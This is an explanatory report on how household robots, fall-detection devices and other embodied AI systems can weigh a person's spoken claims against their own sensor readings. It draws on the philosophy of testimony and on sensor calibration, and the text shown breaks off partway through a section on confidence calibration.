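# How an embodied AI should weigh a person's spoken claims against its own sensor readings

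## What people tell robots, and when sensors can contradict it

An embodied AI senses the physical world and either acts in it or advises someone who is acting in it. Examples include household robots, driverless cars and assistants on camera glasses. These systems learn about their surroundings from their sensors and from what people tell them, and the two can disagree. Suppose a person asks a robot to wipe down the hob and says, "the hob is off," but the robot's thermal camera reads it as hot. If the robot trusts the person and the person is mistaken, it may drag a wet cloth across a live burner. If it trusts the camera and the camera is faulty, it leaves the job undone and wrongly tells the person that the hob is hot.

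A person's claim that the hob is off does not contradict a sensor reading that it is hot, because a hob that someone turned off two minutes ago is still hot. The two conflict only if we also assume that the hob has had time to cool, and a robot that overlooks this assumption will find contradictions where there are none.

A claim is something a person says that can be true or false, unlike an order, a wish or a permission. In philosophy, testimony means a person telling someone that something is so. A sensor reading is a statement about the world that the system derives from its sensors, using software to interpret the raw signal. For example, a thermal camera produces a grid of temperatures, which a program turns into the reading "the hob is hot". A deference policy is the rule by which a system decides how far to follow what a person says. An engineer may have written the rule down, or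 it may exist only as a tendency that a neural network acquired in training.

### How speech and images reach the planner

A robot's planner chooses what to do next. *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, a survey by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), describes planning as one of five functions that a robot repeats during a task: it perceives the current state, anticipates the effects of possible actions, plans, acts, and verifies the outcome. A spoken claim enters during perception, as more evidence about a world that the sensors show only in part.

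Older robots could act on only a narrow range of speech. *When "No Worries" Went Wrong* (Khalastchi, 2026) describes an office robot called Alice, built in a project that began in 2022. Software turned speech into text, an interpreter matched the text against fixed patterns (such as a request to bring an object to a person), and hand-written code defined the robot's possible responses to each pattern. The team later added a language model to the matching step, so that "Do you know Bob's whereabouts?" matched the same pattern as "where is Bob". This design limited the robot to approved actions, but a pattern with slots only for an object and a recipient has no place for any other claim the speaker makes in the same request.

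Newer designs accept a wider range of speech. Many use a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text and produces text. In *Hi Robot* (2025), a high-level vision-language model reads the transcribed speech together with the current camera images and writes short commands for a second network that moves the robot. If the person speaks during a task, the high-level model immediately runs again to choose a command. *EDITH* (2026) adds the transcript as time-aligned captions to video from the person's own viewpoint, so the planner receives the words and scene as a single clip. The model in *VITA-E* (2025) takes the camera image and the user's words and returns a control signal, a spoken reply and an instruction for action.

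In designs like these, claims and orders both arrive as text through the same channel, and the weight a claim gets depends on what the network learned. The alternative is to record where each belief came from. Chen and colleagues propose that a robot record each belief's confidence, origin and freshness, and the conditions under which it acquired the belief. They offer this as a standard for analysing systems and do not suggest that all existing systems meet it. Khalastchi recommends much the same for claims, and adds a field for whether anyone has verified them.

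Speech matters more as robots need less supervision, because people then contribute mainly by talking. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), another survey, ranks robots on six levels of autonomy. At level 2, a person watches constantly, ready to take over. At level 3, the robot understands natural language and the person steps in only on request. At level 5, which is still an aspiration, the person only states goals and preferences.

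### Credulity and stubbornness

A deference policy can be credulous, accepting false claims too often, or stubborn, rejecting true claims too often. Always following either the person or the sensor eliminates one error but maximizes the other. Suppose, for illustration, that in a hundred kitchens a person says the hob is off while the camera reads it as on, and that the person is right in sixty of them. A robot that always follows the person accepts all forty false claims but never rejects a true one. A robot that always follows the camera rejects all forty false claims, but also the sixty true ones.

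Rules between the extremes involve the same trade-off. For example, a robot might believe the person unless its sensor reads the surface as hotter than some threshold. Raising the threshold makes the robot reject fewer true claims but accept more false ones. To reduce both errors, it needs more information, such as a second look, a better sensor or some knowledge of the speaker. Probability then determines how much weight each source deserves. It also helps to know which claims the sensors can provide evidence about, which varies greatly by subject.

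### What sensors can show about a claim

Sensors can best contradict claims about the scene in view, such as that the hob is off, the floor is dry, or the road behind the car is clear. Even then, the view may be poor because a label faces the wall or a chair hides the spill. A robot can often get a better view by moving its camera, but Liu and Yang (2026) point out in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* that looking cannot reveal a preference the person has not stated.

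Some sentences that seem to describe the scene partly express a preference. *Hi Robot* gives the example of a person who tells a tidying robot "that's not trash", and explains that camera images let the robot work out which object the person means. The images are less useful for deciding whether the remark is true. A camera can show a crumpled receipt, but whether the receipt is trash depends on whether somebody still wants it. Even a very confident "trash" label from a classifier therefore does not contradict the owner.

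"I took my pills" is a claim about the past, and a camera that was pointing elsewhere at the time neither supports nor contradicts it. Khalastchi discusses a similar case, based on a published experiment in which a robot on its way to remind someone about medication meets a closed door and takes a detour, and supposes that the person takes the dose during the delay. The robot should ask about the dose before delivering the reminder, but the person's answer is only evidence that they swallowed it. The care plan should therefore determine the response, and the robot should not simply drop the reminder. The robot might also look for traces of what happened, such as a full compartment in the pill organiser. This would count against the claim, but less strongly than direct observation would, since the person may have used another packet.

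A robot can check a claim about a distant place more easily than a claim about the past. If it hears "there's a parcel at the gate", it can go and look, but it cannot go back to observe what happened at eight o'clock. A claim that was true when spoken may also no longer be true. In another of Khalastchi's examples, Charlie said ten minutes ago that the door was locked, but a robot cannot conclude from this that the door is locked now. Asking the person to repeat a claim does not help much either. When a user's statement conflicted with the project's stored records, the software asked the user to confirm before it changed the record, and Khalastchi notes that the confirmation corrected the record without establishing that the statement was true. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) recommends asking a person when the missing information lies outside any channel the robot can use. That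 is sensible, but a false answer is also most likely to go unnoticed in those cases.

A wish such as "I'd like the blue cup" expresses what the speaker wants, and a permission such as "you can throw that out" changes what the robot may do. Neither describes the room, so a thermal camera can't refute them. A permission can still be void if the speaker had no right to give it, as when a guest tells the robot to bin the host's letters. Sensors can provide evidence of preferences, but it usually deserves less weight than speech. Alice's software learned which gestures each person liked from their reactions, including smiles and praise, and Khalastchi ranks a preference inferred in this way below one that the person has stated. A permission that rests on a factual claim holds only if the claim is true. For example, "Go ahead and wipe it, the hob's off" permits the robot to wipe the hob only if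 it is cold.

People also make claims about the sensors themselves, such as "your lens is dirty". Such a claim gives the robot a reason to doubt its reading of the hob, but no evidence about how hot the hob is. Philosophers call information that removes or weakens a reason for belief a defeater. The robot cannot simply trust the suspect camera, but it can check whether a smear stays in the same place in the image as the camera moves, measure the same surface with a second sensor, or test the camera on an object of known temperature. Checking matters more here than for most claims, because a robot that accepted every such remark would let anyone talk it out of an inconvenient reading, while dismissing them all would leave it unaware of faults that it cannot detect for itself.

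An order is neither true nor false, but it often contains a claim. "Bring the cup from the table" implies that there is a table with a cup on it, so a robot that finds the table bare learns that the speaker was wrong about something. *CIRRA* (2026), a study of household robots that receive new orders in the middle of a task, includes several examples in its test set. "Throw away the broken umbrella" implies that an umbrella is broken, and the test's answer key marks it as a case for clarification. "The delivery person is waiting at the gate - go now!" explicitly gives a claim as the reason to hurry. The correct response in the key is to drop the current task, which is reasonable when a false claim would only lead to a wasted trip to the gate. The robot should be less trusting if it is ordered to empty a pan that the speaker believes is cold, since a hot pan could cause burns.

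### First-person authority

The remaining claims are about the speaker's own state, such as "I'm not hurt", "I'm cold" or "I was just about to pick that up." First-person authority is the view that people are normally the best judges of their own pain, feelings and intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003, revised November 2026) reports that most philosophers accept some version of the underlying idea, which is that beliefs about one's own mind are more secure than beliefs about the outside world, and that each person has a way of forming them that nobody else can use. Few now think that all such beliefs are infallible.

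The case for deferring to a speaker is strongest for sensations. Many philosophers hold that a pain is exactly as it seems to the person, so someone who feels no pain has none, and a sensor could detect nothing that would prove them wrong. Another view, sometimes attributed to Wittgenstein, is that people treat each other as authorities on their own minds by social convention, and someone who answers "I believe it's raining" with "no, you don't" has misunderstood that convention. The first view implies that a robot should defer because the speaker is probably right, so evidence that the speaker is unreliable would weaken the case. The second implies that flat contradiction is inappropriate even when the speaker may be wrong.

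Detecting pain from the outside also raises what the philosopher Alvin Goldman calls the problem of calibration. Any method of doing so, such as a brain scan, depends on earlier studies that matched its readings to what people said they felt. The same is true of a robot that estimates pain from faces or heart rates, if its training data came from people's own reports. The robot might flag one report as unusual, but it could hardly show that such reports are unreliable in general, because its own accuracy depends on them.

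The limits of people's authority about their own minds are just as important for a deference policy. People can be wrong about their own attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who trusts her mother but believes her therapist when he tells her that she distrusts her. People are also often wrong about why they did something. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that people choosing among identical products explained their choice by quality, when position had apparently driven it. Wilson later conceded that this result concerned unconscious causes and did not undermine people's access to their present states. So "I moved the pan because the handle was loose" deserves less deference than "my hand hurts". "It didn't hurt last night" also deserves less, because it depends on memory. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel goes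 further and suspects that judgments about the world are more secure than judgments about experience. He and the psychologist Russell Hurlburt studied introspective reports together and still disagreed at the end about how far to trust them.

People's authority about their own minds has two more limits. First, they may not say what they know. Someone who knows their hip hurts may deny it to avoid a night in hospital. Second, the authority doesn't extend to the rest of the body. "I'm not hurt" can mean that nothing hurts or that nothing is injured, and a person with a cracked bone may be right about the first and wrong about the second. Similarly, someone who says "I'll turn the hob off in a minute" is the authority on what they intend, but has no special authority on whether the hob will be off in a minute.

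### A fallen person who says "I'm fine"

Suppose an older person has fallen in their bedroom and says "I'm fine". A motion sensor shows that they are still on the floor, and a heart-rate sensor shows a fast pulse. The reply can combine several kinds of statement. It may mean that nothing hurts, and the speaker is the authority on that. The fast pulse does not disprove it, because fright and the effort of trying to stand also raise the pulse. It may mean that nothing is injured, which a lack of pain supports but does not prove. It may mean that they can get up, which the motion sensor can check over the next few minutes. Or it may express a wish that nobody be called.

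Wrongly believing the person and wrongly believing the sensor both cause harm. In *Evaluation of Nobi Pilot, Lancashire and South Cumbria*, Capstick, Akhtar and colleagues studied 800 Nobi lamps, ceiling lights that detect falls by camera and vital signs by radar, in English care homes. They cite a review in which about a fifth of older people who fell spent more than an hour on the floor. Dehydration, pressure injuries and muscle breakdown are among the effects they list, and a robot that believes a false "I'm fine" risks all of them. The same region had earlier tried a cheaper radar sensor that reported falls that hadn't happened, and staff developed alarm fatigue.

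Published accounts differ on how the Nobi lamp handles the person's reply. Easterseals Tech's *The Nobi Lamp* (2024) says that the lamp asks whether the person fell and alerts caregivers unless the answer is a clear "no". HME Business' *Smart Lamp Detects, Helps Prevent Falls for Seniors* (2023) gives the same rule and adds that silence also summons help. In Lancaster University's *Lancashire and South Cumbria Care home falls cut by a third*, the lamp asks whether the person is okay and messages staff if the person doesn't respond or calls for help. According to Healthcare Brew (2026), it asks whether the person needs help. Capstick and colleagues describe an immediate alert to staff phones once the lamp detects a fall, which would not wait for an answer. Different settings or software versions may explain these differences.

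The wording of the question matters. "Did you fall?" asks about an event the lamp has just observed, so the person's answer can conflict directly with the camera's reading. "Are you okay?" asks about the person's own state, and "do you need help?" nearly asks what the person wants. According to the Easterseals Tech account, a resident who says "I'm fine" has not given a clear "no", so the lamp alerts the staff. According to the Lancaster account, the same answer would seem to stop the message, because it is neither silence nor a call for help.

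Smartwatch makers give the wearer's reply more weight. Apple lets the wearer dismiss the alert after a hard fall by tapping "I'm OK". If the watch detects movement, it waits for a reply and does not call automatically. If the wearer has been still for about a minute, it starts a 30-second countdown, with an alarm that grows louder, and then calls the emergency services. In Apple's description, the decision to call depends on movement and the reply, not on the pulse. The watch also logs each fall unless the wearer answers that they did not fall. Relying on the reply makes some sense because, as Apple warns, the watch can mistake high-impact activity for a fall. Google's Pixel Watch works similarly. *How Google Pixel Watch knows when you fall* (Cormie, 2023) shows its two buttons, "I fell & need help" and "I'm OK", and Google says that the watch places a call after a further 60 seconds if the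 wearer does not move, respond or dismiss the alert.

A device that treats a movement as a reply could mistake an involuntary movement for one. The wearer of a pendant alarm from the charity Age UK cancels a false alarm by shaking the pendant. The charity offers to leave this feature out for people with epilepsy, Parkinson's disease or tremors, who could shake the pendant involuntarily and signal that they are fine without meaning to.

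On the watches, one tap covers everything "I'm OK" might mean, including that the person isn't in pain, doesn't want a call, and can get up. A system with a camera in the room could assess each claim separately. It could accept the person's word about pain, note that they don't want a call, and keep watching to see whether they get up. If they are on their feet a minute later, that confirms they could get up. If they are still on the floor after ten minutes, that claim looks doubtful, and the system can act on the doubt without disputing what they said about how they feel.

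## Whether a person's word is itself a reason to believe

Suppose the robot is in the hallway, where it cannot see the kitchen, and someone calls out that the hob is off. Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer needs some reason to trust the speaker. Reductionists think so, while anti-reductionists hold that the hearer may accept the claim unless there is a reason to doubt it (a "defeater"). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* notes that C. A. J. Coady used these names in 1973 and that reductionism places the heavier burden on the hearer.

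Reductionism is named for its claim that learning from others reduces to more basic abilities. On this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, a hearer perceives that someone has spoken, remembers that such reports have usually proved right, and infers that this one is probably right too.

### Reductionism

David Hume gave the classic statement of the view in *Of Miracles* (1748, reprinted 1910). He argues that nothing in a report itself connects it with the facts. We believe witnesses because experience has taught us that memory is fairly reliable, that people tend to tell the truth, and that they are ashamed to be caught lying. Trust should therefore vary with experience. Hume finds grounds for suspicion when witnesses contradict one another, are few, have a stake in what they claim, or speak hesitantly or too vehemently.

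Coady and others object that nobody could collect the experience this requires. A hearer often relies on Bill to check what Alice says, and then on Carly to check what Bill says. People also don't have time to verify personally everything they have heard about history, medicine and other subjects.

Elizabeth Fricker concedes much of this. In *Against Gullibility* (1994), she calls it hopeless to show that testimony is generally reliable without relying on testimony, because children acquire their language and their picture of the world by trusting adults. But her view, called local reductionism, is that a hearer needs only grounds for trusting this speaker about this utterance, which is a much weaker requirement. Fricker divides trustworthiness into sincerity and competence. A speaker is competent about a claim if it would be true were they to make it sincerely. Someone who gets many things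 wrong can still be competent about what they had for breakfast or whether a familiar object is on the table in front of them. A generally reliable person can be a poor source when emotionally involved or badly placed to know. For example, someone calling from the bedroom is worse placed to report on the hob than someone standing at it, because they are relying on memory.

Fricker says hearers must stay alert to signs of insincerity or error but need not investigate everyone they meet. They may assume a speaker is sincere until such a sign appears. They may also assume the speaker is competent about everyday things in view, very recent events in the speaker's life, and basic personal facts such as a name or workplace. On other subjects, they need to know something about the speaker.

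Critics reply that even this is too strict. A traveller in an unfamiliar country who asks a stranger the way to a hotel seems entitled to believe the answer, despite knowing almost nothing about the stranger, and a three-year-old seems entitled to believe a parent without having checked the parent's record.

### Anti-reductionism

According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018), Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid held that testimony is a basic source of knowledge, and he compared it to perception. People trust their eyes without first proving them reliable, and Reid thought that nature, or God, had also disposed them to tell the truth, to believe what others tell them, and to sense when a speaker is not to be trusted. He called the disposition to believe others the "principle of credulity". His term does not imply error, though "credulity" does elsewhere in this report. In his *Inquiry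 into the Human Mind* (1764), quoted in *T. Reid's argument*, Reid argues against Hume that if trust came from reasoning and experience, it would grow with them, but it is strongest in children, and experience restrains it.

Tyler Burge tries to derive default trust in what people say from the nature of reason. *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham, 2016) sets out his argument. An intelligible statement is a sign that its source is rational, and a rational source is a sign of truth because rational beings form mostly true beliefs. So an intelligible statement is a sign of truth, and a hearer may accept it unless there are stronger reasons not to.

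A rational person may lie when it is in their interest. Burge answers this objection by saying that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of personal interest. Lying goes against this function, and a hearer may presume that a speaker is not lying unless there are special grounds for suspicion.

Graham accepts default trust but doubts that Burge has shown why it is right. Something can have a function but seldom perform it. A rabbit's alarm response, for example, has the function of detecting danger, but most of its alarms may be false. People also learn much of what they report through perception, and Burge later gave up the view that perception must be reliable. If Graham is right, only observation can show how often what people say is true. A robot's designers would then have to measure this for the speakers and subjects the robot will meet.

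### Lackey's middle position

Jennifer Lackey argues that a hearer is justified in believing a speaker only if the speaker is in fact reliable and the hearer has some positive reason to rely on them, though that reason need only be enough to make relying on them not irrational. She illustrates the hearer's requirement with a case in which someone sees aliens drop a notebook, apparently written in English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no evidence against the report, but also no idea whether aliens record facts, write fiction or even use English words in the same way, so believing it would be irrational. A household robot usually has more information about the speaker, such as that they live there and can recognise a hob.

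Under the second requirement, a hearer can do everything right and still learn nothing, because the speaker was unreliable in a way the hearer could not detect. So when a robot accepts a false claim, its policy for weighing claims may not be at fault.

Another of Lackey's cases shows why a true belief is not always knowledge. Quinn is so infatuated with Kevin that he believes anything Kevin says. Kevin truthfully says he is moving to Brooklyn, and Quinn believes him. Lackey denies that Quinn knows this, because Quinn would have believed Kevin even against overwhelming evidence that he was lying. A robot that accepts every claim about the hob is like Quinn. In a careful household it might be right nearly all the time, and its record there would not show that it ignores contrary evidence.

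### The argument for default trust

The case for accepting claims by default can be laid out in four steps:

1. People mostly say what they believe.
2. They are mostly right about ordinary matters in front of them.
3. A hearer cannot check everything.
4. So a hearer should accept what people say about ordinary matters unless something counts against it.

Reductionists can agree with the first two steps. Fricker relies on both as commonsense facts about people. But the argument was made with human hearers in mind, and a robot with a camera can often check a claim by looking.

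Looking at the hob does not affect whether the first premise is true. Fricker thinks hearers can often detect insincerity from a speaker's manner, because few people are expert at hiding it. Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, argues that psychological research on detecting deception undermines this, because hearers who monitor speakers for trustworthiness do no better than those who trust blindly. A robot should therefore be slow to discount a claim because the speaker sounded nervous. Discounting claims for that reason could also lead it to distrust some kinds of speaker unfairly. Michaelian's point does not apply to looking at the hob, which tests the claim rather than the speaker.

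Sincerity also varies with the subject. Few people have a motive to lie about a hob, but someone who has fallen and dreads hospital may have a strong motive to lie about the fall. Evidence that people are usually honest with each other doesn't establish that they are equally honest with machines.

A report can be useful even if the speaker does not believe it. Lackey imagines a creationist teacher who does not believe in evolution but teaches it accurately from textbooks, and argues that her pupils gain knowledge from her. Similarly, if a visitor reads "off" aloud from the hob's display while suspecting that the display is broken, the robot still learns what the display shows.

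The second premise depends on the speaker's basis for the claim. Someone who says "The hob is off" may be looking at the dial, remembering that they turned it off, or assuming it's off because they always turn it off. Only in the first case are they clearly describing something in front of them. A robot that can see where the person is standing has some evidence of which case applies.

This premise is also hard to apply in a dispute because it concerns everything people say about ordinary matters, not just the claims that conflict with a sensor reading. A reasonably good sensor's readings conflict with false claims more often than with true ones, so false claims are more common among disputed claims than among claims in general. Someone who is right about the hob 98 times in 100 will be right less often when the camera reading conflicts with what they say, so the robot cannot dismiss the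 reading on the basis of that overall record.

The third premise is weakened most. A robot facing the hob can check the claim in a second. But it cannot check what happened at breakfast, and going to another room to check takes time. Its ability to check also depends partly on testimony, because people labelled many of the images from which its software learned to recognise a hob.

A person's word still has value without the third premise, because the first two make a claim likely to be true. The third explains why a hearer may accept the claim without investigating further. A robot with a clear view of the hob should still count the person's statement as evidence, but it has less excuse for relying on it alone.

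For such a robot, the two main theories are similar in practice. Fricker requires hearers to stay alert for signs of trouble, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some anti-reductionists, including Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, require this too. Under both theories, the robot should take a hot reading into account. The theories differ more about the call from the hallway, especially when the speaker is a stranger. An anti-reductionist would let the robot accept the stranger's word, while a local reductionist would first want some reason to think the stranger knows about the hob.

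### Whether a contrary reading always defeats a claim

Fricker distinguishes defeaters that are strong evidence that a proposition is false from those that only cancel the hearer's right to presume that it is true. Suppose a person says at noon that the hob has been off since breakfast. A thermal camera reading of 200°C on one ring is strong evidence against the claim. If the robot instead has no view of the hob but knows that other people have been cooking while the speaker was in the garden, it can no longer presume that the speaker knows whether the hob is off. It has no direct evidence that the hob is on, but it has a reason to look.

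Even a strong defeater can be defeated, and testimony sometimes defeats perception. In another of Lackey's examples, a reliable eye doctor tells Persia that her drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours. She ignores him, walks outside and sees a badger. The doctor is wrong and her eyes are working well, but she still isn't justified in believing the badger is there, because she had good reason to distrust her sight. Likewise, if a technician who has just serviced the robot says its thermal camera has lost its calibration, the robot should stop relying on the 200°C reading until it has tested the camera, even if the camera is fine. The same remark from somebody who knows nothing about the camera would carry less weight.

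Hume opens his essay with an old argument for always preferring perception to testimony, which he credits to the churchman John Tillotson. On this argument, the Apostles' testimony can be no stronger than what they themselves saw, and it weakens as it passes to others, so it cannot overturn what a person's own senses show now. The argument works only if the hearer's senses are at least as good as the witness's, and a robot's may not be. If someone says "I'm holding my hand just above it and it's cold", their skin may be a better guide to its temperature than a camera across the room.

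Expert testimony raises the opposite question, whether a person's word could ever make the reading irrelevant. Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's testimony replaces a hearer's other reasons instead of adding to them. Lackey and Katherine Dormandy reply that it is only a very strong reason to weigh with the others. Lackey points out that on the replacement view, a person could be justified in believing an otherwise reliable pastor who says that women are inferior to men. Lackey and Dormandy's view suits a robot better. If an appliance engineer's word replaced the camera's evidence, a reading of 300°C would make no more difference than one of 20°C, and the robot would be treating the engineer as Quinn treats Kevin.

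### Hume's rule applied to the hob

If neither the person's claim nor the sensor reading automatically takes precedence, the robot needs a way to compare them. It can adapt Hume's rule that a report can establish a miracle only if the report's being false would be more miraculous than the event itself. When someone tells Hume that a dead man has come back to life, he asks whether it is more probable that the person is deceiving him or has been deceived, or that the event really happened, and he rejects the greater miracle. For ordinary events, the same rule compares how improbable it is that the report is false with how improbable the event is. A later section expresses this comparison numerically.

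Suppose first that the person says they switched the hob off two minutes ago, and the camera shows that the ring is hot. A ring normally stays hot for that long, so the claim is consistent with the reading, and it could be false only if the person had made a mistake or lied. The rule therefore favours believing the person, though the ring is still too hot to wipe.

The robot has more reason to doubt the claim that the hob has been off since breakfast. If the claim is true, something else must explain the camera's reading of 200°C at noon, such as a fault in the camera or a hot pan that somebody has just set down on the ring. But people fairly often leave a ring on or turn it on again. If the camera has been accurate and no pan is in view, a false report is the more likely explanation, so the robot should think the hob is probably on.

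Hume adds that we should subtract the weaker evidence from the stronger and believe only as firmly as the remainder allows. A hundred observations against fifty justify only a doubtful expectation, while a hundred against one justify fairly strong confidence. Since camera faults and forgotten hobs both happen, the robot should keep some doubt even after it has decided which is more likely.

Fricker recommends applying the rule by first estimating the speaker's trustworthiness, before considering how incredible the claim is, and then weighing that estimate against the other evidence. This avoids counting the same evidence twice. For example, a robot would count a camera reading twice if it trusted the speaker less because the camera disagreed, and then weighed that lowered trust against the same reading.

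The rule also depends on how much the hearer has experienced. Hume mentions an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost because he had never experienced anything like it. Hume thought the prince reasoned well, though he was wrong. A robot trained in kitchens where hobs cool quickly could make the same mistake in a kitchen with solid iron hotplates, which stay hot much longer. It would hardly believe a resident who said that a very hot plate had been off for ten minutes, though the resident knows this is normal.

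### When two observers are equally reliable

Hume's rule is most useful when one error is clearly less likely than the other. Philosophers have also studied disagreement between epistemic peers, who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it.

Adam Elga, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), imagines two friends who watch a horse race and disagree about which horse won. If one of them thought beforehand that each was equally likely to be wrong in such a dispute, he should now think each equally likely to be right. This is the equal weight view. David Christensen reached a similar conclusion the same year with two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other gets $45. If both have been equally accurate in the past, each should become much less confident. Christensen also requires each to judge the other's reliability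 on grounds independent of the disputed sum. The friend who got $43 can't fairly keep that answer by arguing that the other must be bad at arithmetic for getting $45. This requirement closely resembles Fricker's caution about counting evidence twice.

Thomas Kelly objects that giving both opinions equal weight ignores how well each person reasoned. If one friend reasoned correctly from the evidence and the other made a mistake, he thinks the first can be justified in staying more confident, because the original evidence still supports the correct answer. In his later work, he accepts that the disagreement is also evidence, but holds that the rational response depends on all the available evidence, including what the two started with.

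The person and the robot are seldom peers in this sense, because their evidence usually differs. The person may have looked at the dial, while the robot's camera measured the heat of the ring. Splitting the difference would waste information. If the dial points to off and the ring is hot, the hob may have been on until recently, or its switch may have failed and left the ring on. A failed switch is dangerous, and neither observation alone would suggest it.

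A closer match would be a person and a robot looking at the same dial from the same distance, where the person reads it as off and the robot's software reads it as on. If they have been equally accurate with dials, Elga and Christensen would have the robot treat the two answers as about equally likely. On Kelly's view, the better answer depends on who read the dial correctly, but the robot cannot tell at the time whether it did, so equal weight is the more usable policy. Kelly's point matters more to someone who later examines the saved image. If the image plainly shows "on", the robot had better evidence than its even odds suggested, and its software should have read the dial with more confidence.

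Christensen allows an exception when one answer is absurd. If one friend says that each diner owes $450, which is more than the whole bill, the other may reasonably conclude that the first has reasoned badly this time. The exception can also apply to the robot's own readings. If its camera shows the hob at 4,000°C, far hotter than any hob could get, the robot should doubt the camera before it doubts the person.

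### Giving an assurance

In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), Richard Moran argues that being told something gives the hearer a different kind of reason to believe it than evidence does. He holds that the speaker takes responsibility for the statement's truth, and that this is what makes it a reason to believe. If the statement proves false, the hearer has a right to complain. A thermal camera takes no responsibility for its readings, so someone misled by a false one could complain only to its maker or the person who maintains it.

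Moran borrows a contrast between a photograph and a drawing from the philosopher Paul Grice's article *Meaning* (1957). A photograph of a lit ring is evidence that the ring was lit, whatever the photographer intended, but a drawing is evidence of this only if the person who drew it meant to show how things were.

Moran also points out that a footprint loses its value as evidence if someone left it deliberately to make others believe something. People always make statements deliberately, often to produce a belief, yet hearers do not usually dismiss the statements for that reason. He concludes that statements cannot give reasons to believe in the way footprints do. A review of Moran's book *The Exchange of Words* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that deliberate evidence is suspect only when someone has planted it to mislead. A person who puts a "hot" sign beside a ring does so to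 make others believe it is hot, and the sign is still good evidence.

Lackey doubts that an assurance adds anything to a hearer's justification. Suppose a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. Only you have received an assurance, but if Evelyn knows as much about your friend as you do, her belief seems just as well supported as yours.

Burge distinguishes speech from instruments in another way. In *Interlocution, Perception, and Memory* (1997), he says that we are not entitled to understand a clock's output as an assertion, so the default trust that he derives from reason does not extend to it. Someone who relies on a clock needs other grounds, such as its past accuracy. On this view, a thermal camera starts without the trust that a person's statement receives, though this difference matters much less once the robot has records of how often each source is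 wrong.

### If the hearer is not a person

Some of these conclusions, most clearly Moran's, depend on whether the hearer is a person. A person who is told that the hob is off can complain if it was on. If a robot is not the kind of thing people owe answers to, it gains no such right and can use the statement only as evidence. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Moran accepts that someone who overhears an assurance can gain the same reason to believe it as the person addressed, because both know that the speaker is answerable for it. A robot could gain that reason by overhearing one resident assure another that the hob is off. If the speaker is alone with the robot, there may be nobody else with a right to complain, unless the speaker expects the robot to pass the message on.

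Some versions of the assurance view also require the hearer to recognise what the speaker intends the hearer to believe, and why. Critics object that children cannot do this until about age five or six, although they clearly learn from their parents before then. If toddlers can learn from testimony without this ability, a robot's lack of it should not rule out the robot learning that way too.

Burge's default trust depends on understanding. *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) identifies two entitlements in his account, one to rely on one's own understanding of what was said and the other to rely on the rationality of its source. A person who understands a statement may therefore accept it without any record of the speaker's accuracy. The same argument applies to a robot that understands the statement. A robot that only processes the words has no such entitlement and must base its trust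 on how often similar statements have proved true. Fricker calls this treating speakers as a barometer, finding correlations between the sounds people make and the state of the world without treating them as agents. She does not count what is learned this way as knowledge from testimony, though it could still be accurate enough to keep a robot from wiping a hot stove ring.

Fricker also expects hearers to be able to defend their beliefs, at least by saying that the speaker seemed sincere and was in a position to know. People can normally do this. A robot that cannot would not have knowledge by her standard, but its designers could still have good grounds for its policy if they had tested how often people in such homes are right about their hobs. In later work, she exempts young children from needing positive reasons, since they must trust adults to learn at all. This exemption is harder to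 justify for a robot whose designers can supply those reasons in advance.

A person with the same camera and the same knowledge of the speaker should reach the same conclusion about the ring as the robot, because how often people forget a hob and how often a thermal camera fails do not depend on who is weighing the claim against the reading.

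## What a sensor reading is worth

To compare a person's claim with a camera reading, a robot needs to know how often such readings are wrong. The reading "the hob is hot" is produced in several steps, and an error can enter at any of them. A sensor measures something physical, a calibration converts the signal into degrees, software picks out an object and labels it, and the planner receives a sentence.

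### From heat to a sentence

A thermal camera measures the infrared radiation that reaches it, which is only an indirect guide to temperature. Glass blocks most of the radiation these cameras use, so a camera pointed at an oven door measures the door and not the food behind it. Polished steel emits little infrared and reflects a lot, so a hot pan can look cool. A laser scanner's beam may pass through a glass door, which the robot then treats as an opening, and a mirror can make the scanner record a room that isn't there. Glare can hide the markings on a dial from an ordinary camera, and a greasy lens blurs the whole image.

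Calibration then converts the radiation into degrees. The conversion assumes a value for emissivity, which is how readily a surface gives off infrared. A camera set up for ceramic surfaces will show hot bare steel as far cooler than it is. Readings can also drift as the camera warms up.

Next, software picks out the objects in the image. It may miss a small ring under a wide pan, attribute the pan's heat to the ring, or find the right shape but give it the wrong label. In *HoloAgent-0*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that first searches its stored map for whatever the user asked for. They warn that this quick search can return the wrong object if it looks similar, especially if the object is small or the map is out of date. A vision-language model therefore checks the view before the robot commits to going there. If the check fails, the robot turns to collect more views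 and tries again.

The last step puts the result into words. If the planner receives "the hob is on" when the ring has only residual heat, the sentence is false even though the temperature and the label were both correct. "The front ring was at 200°C at 12:04" would have avoided the error. The planner also loses information if it isn't told how reliable the sentence is. In HoloAgent-0, the perception software sends confidence scores and supporting views with each detection.

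The right check depends on where the error arose. A second image from the same thermal camera would repeat an emissivity error, but a contact thermometer would expose it. Looking from another angle may correct a wrong label. The robot can correct "the hob is on" just by adding the temperature and time that the sentence left out. A vision-language model can register a scene correctly and still answer wrongly, which a later section covers.

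### How often a confident reading is right

"Calibration" has a second meaning, which concerns confidence. Detectors and vision-language models often attach a confidence score to their output, such as 90% for "the hob is on". The scores are calibrated if nine in ten of the readings with 90% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. A robot could then treat the score as the probability that the reading is right when weighing it against a claim. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. To calculate it, researchers group a model's answers by confidence, find the gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

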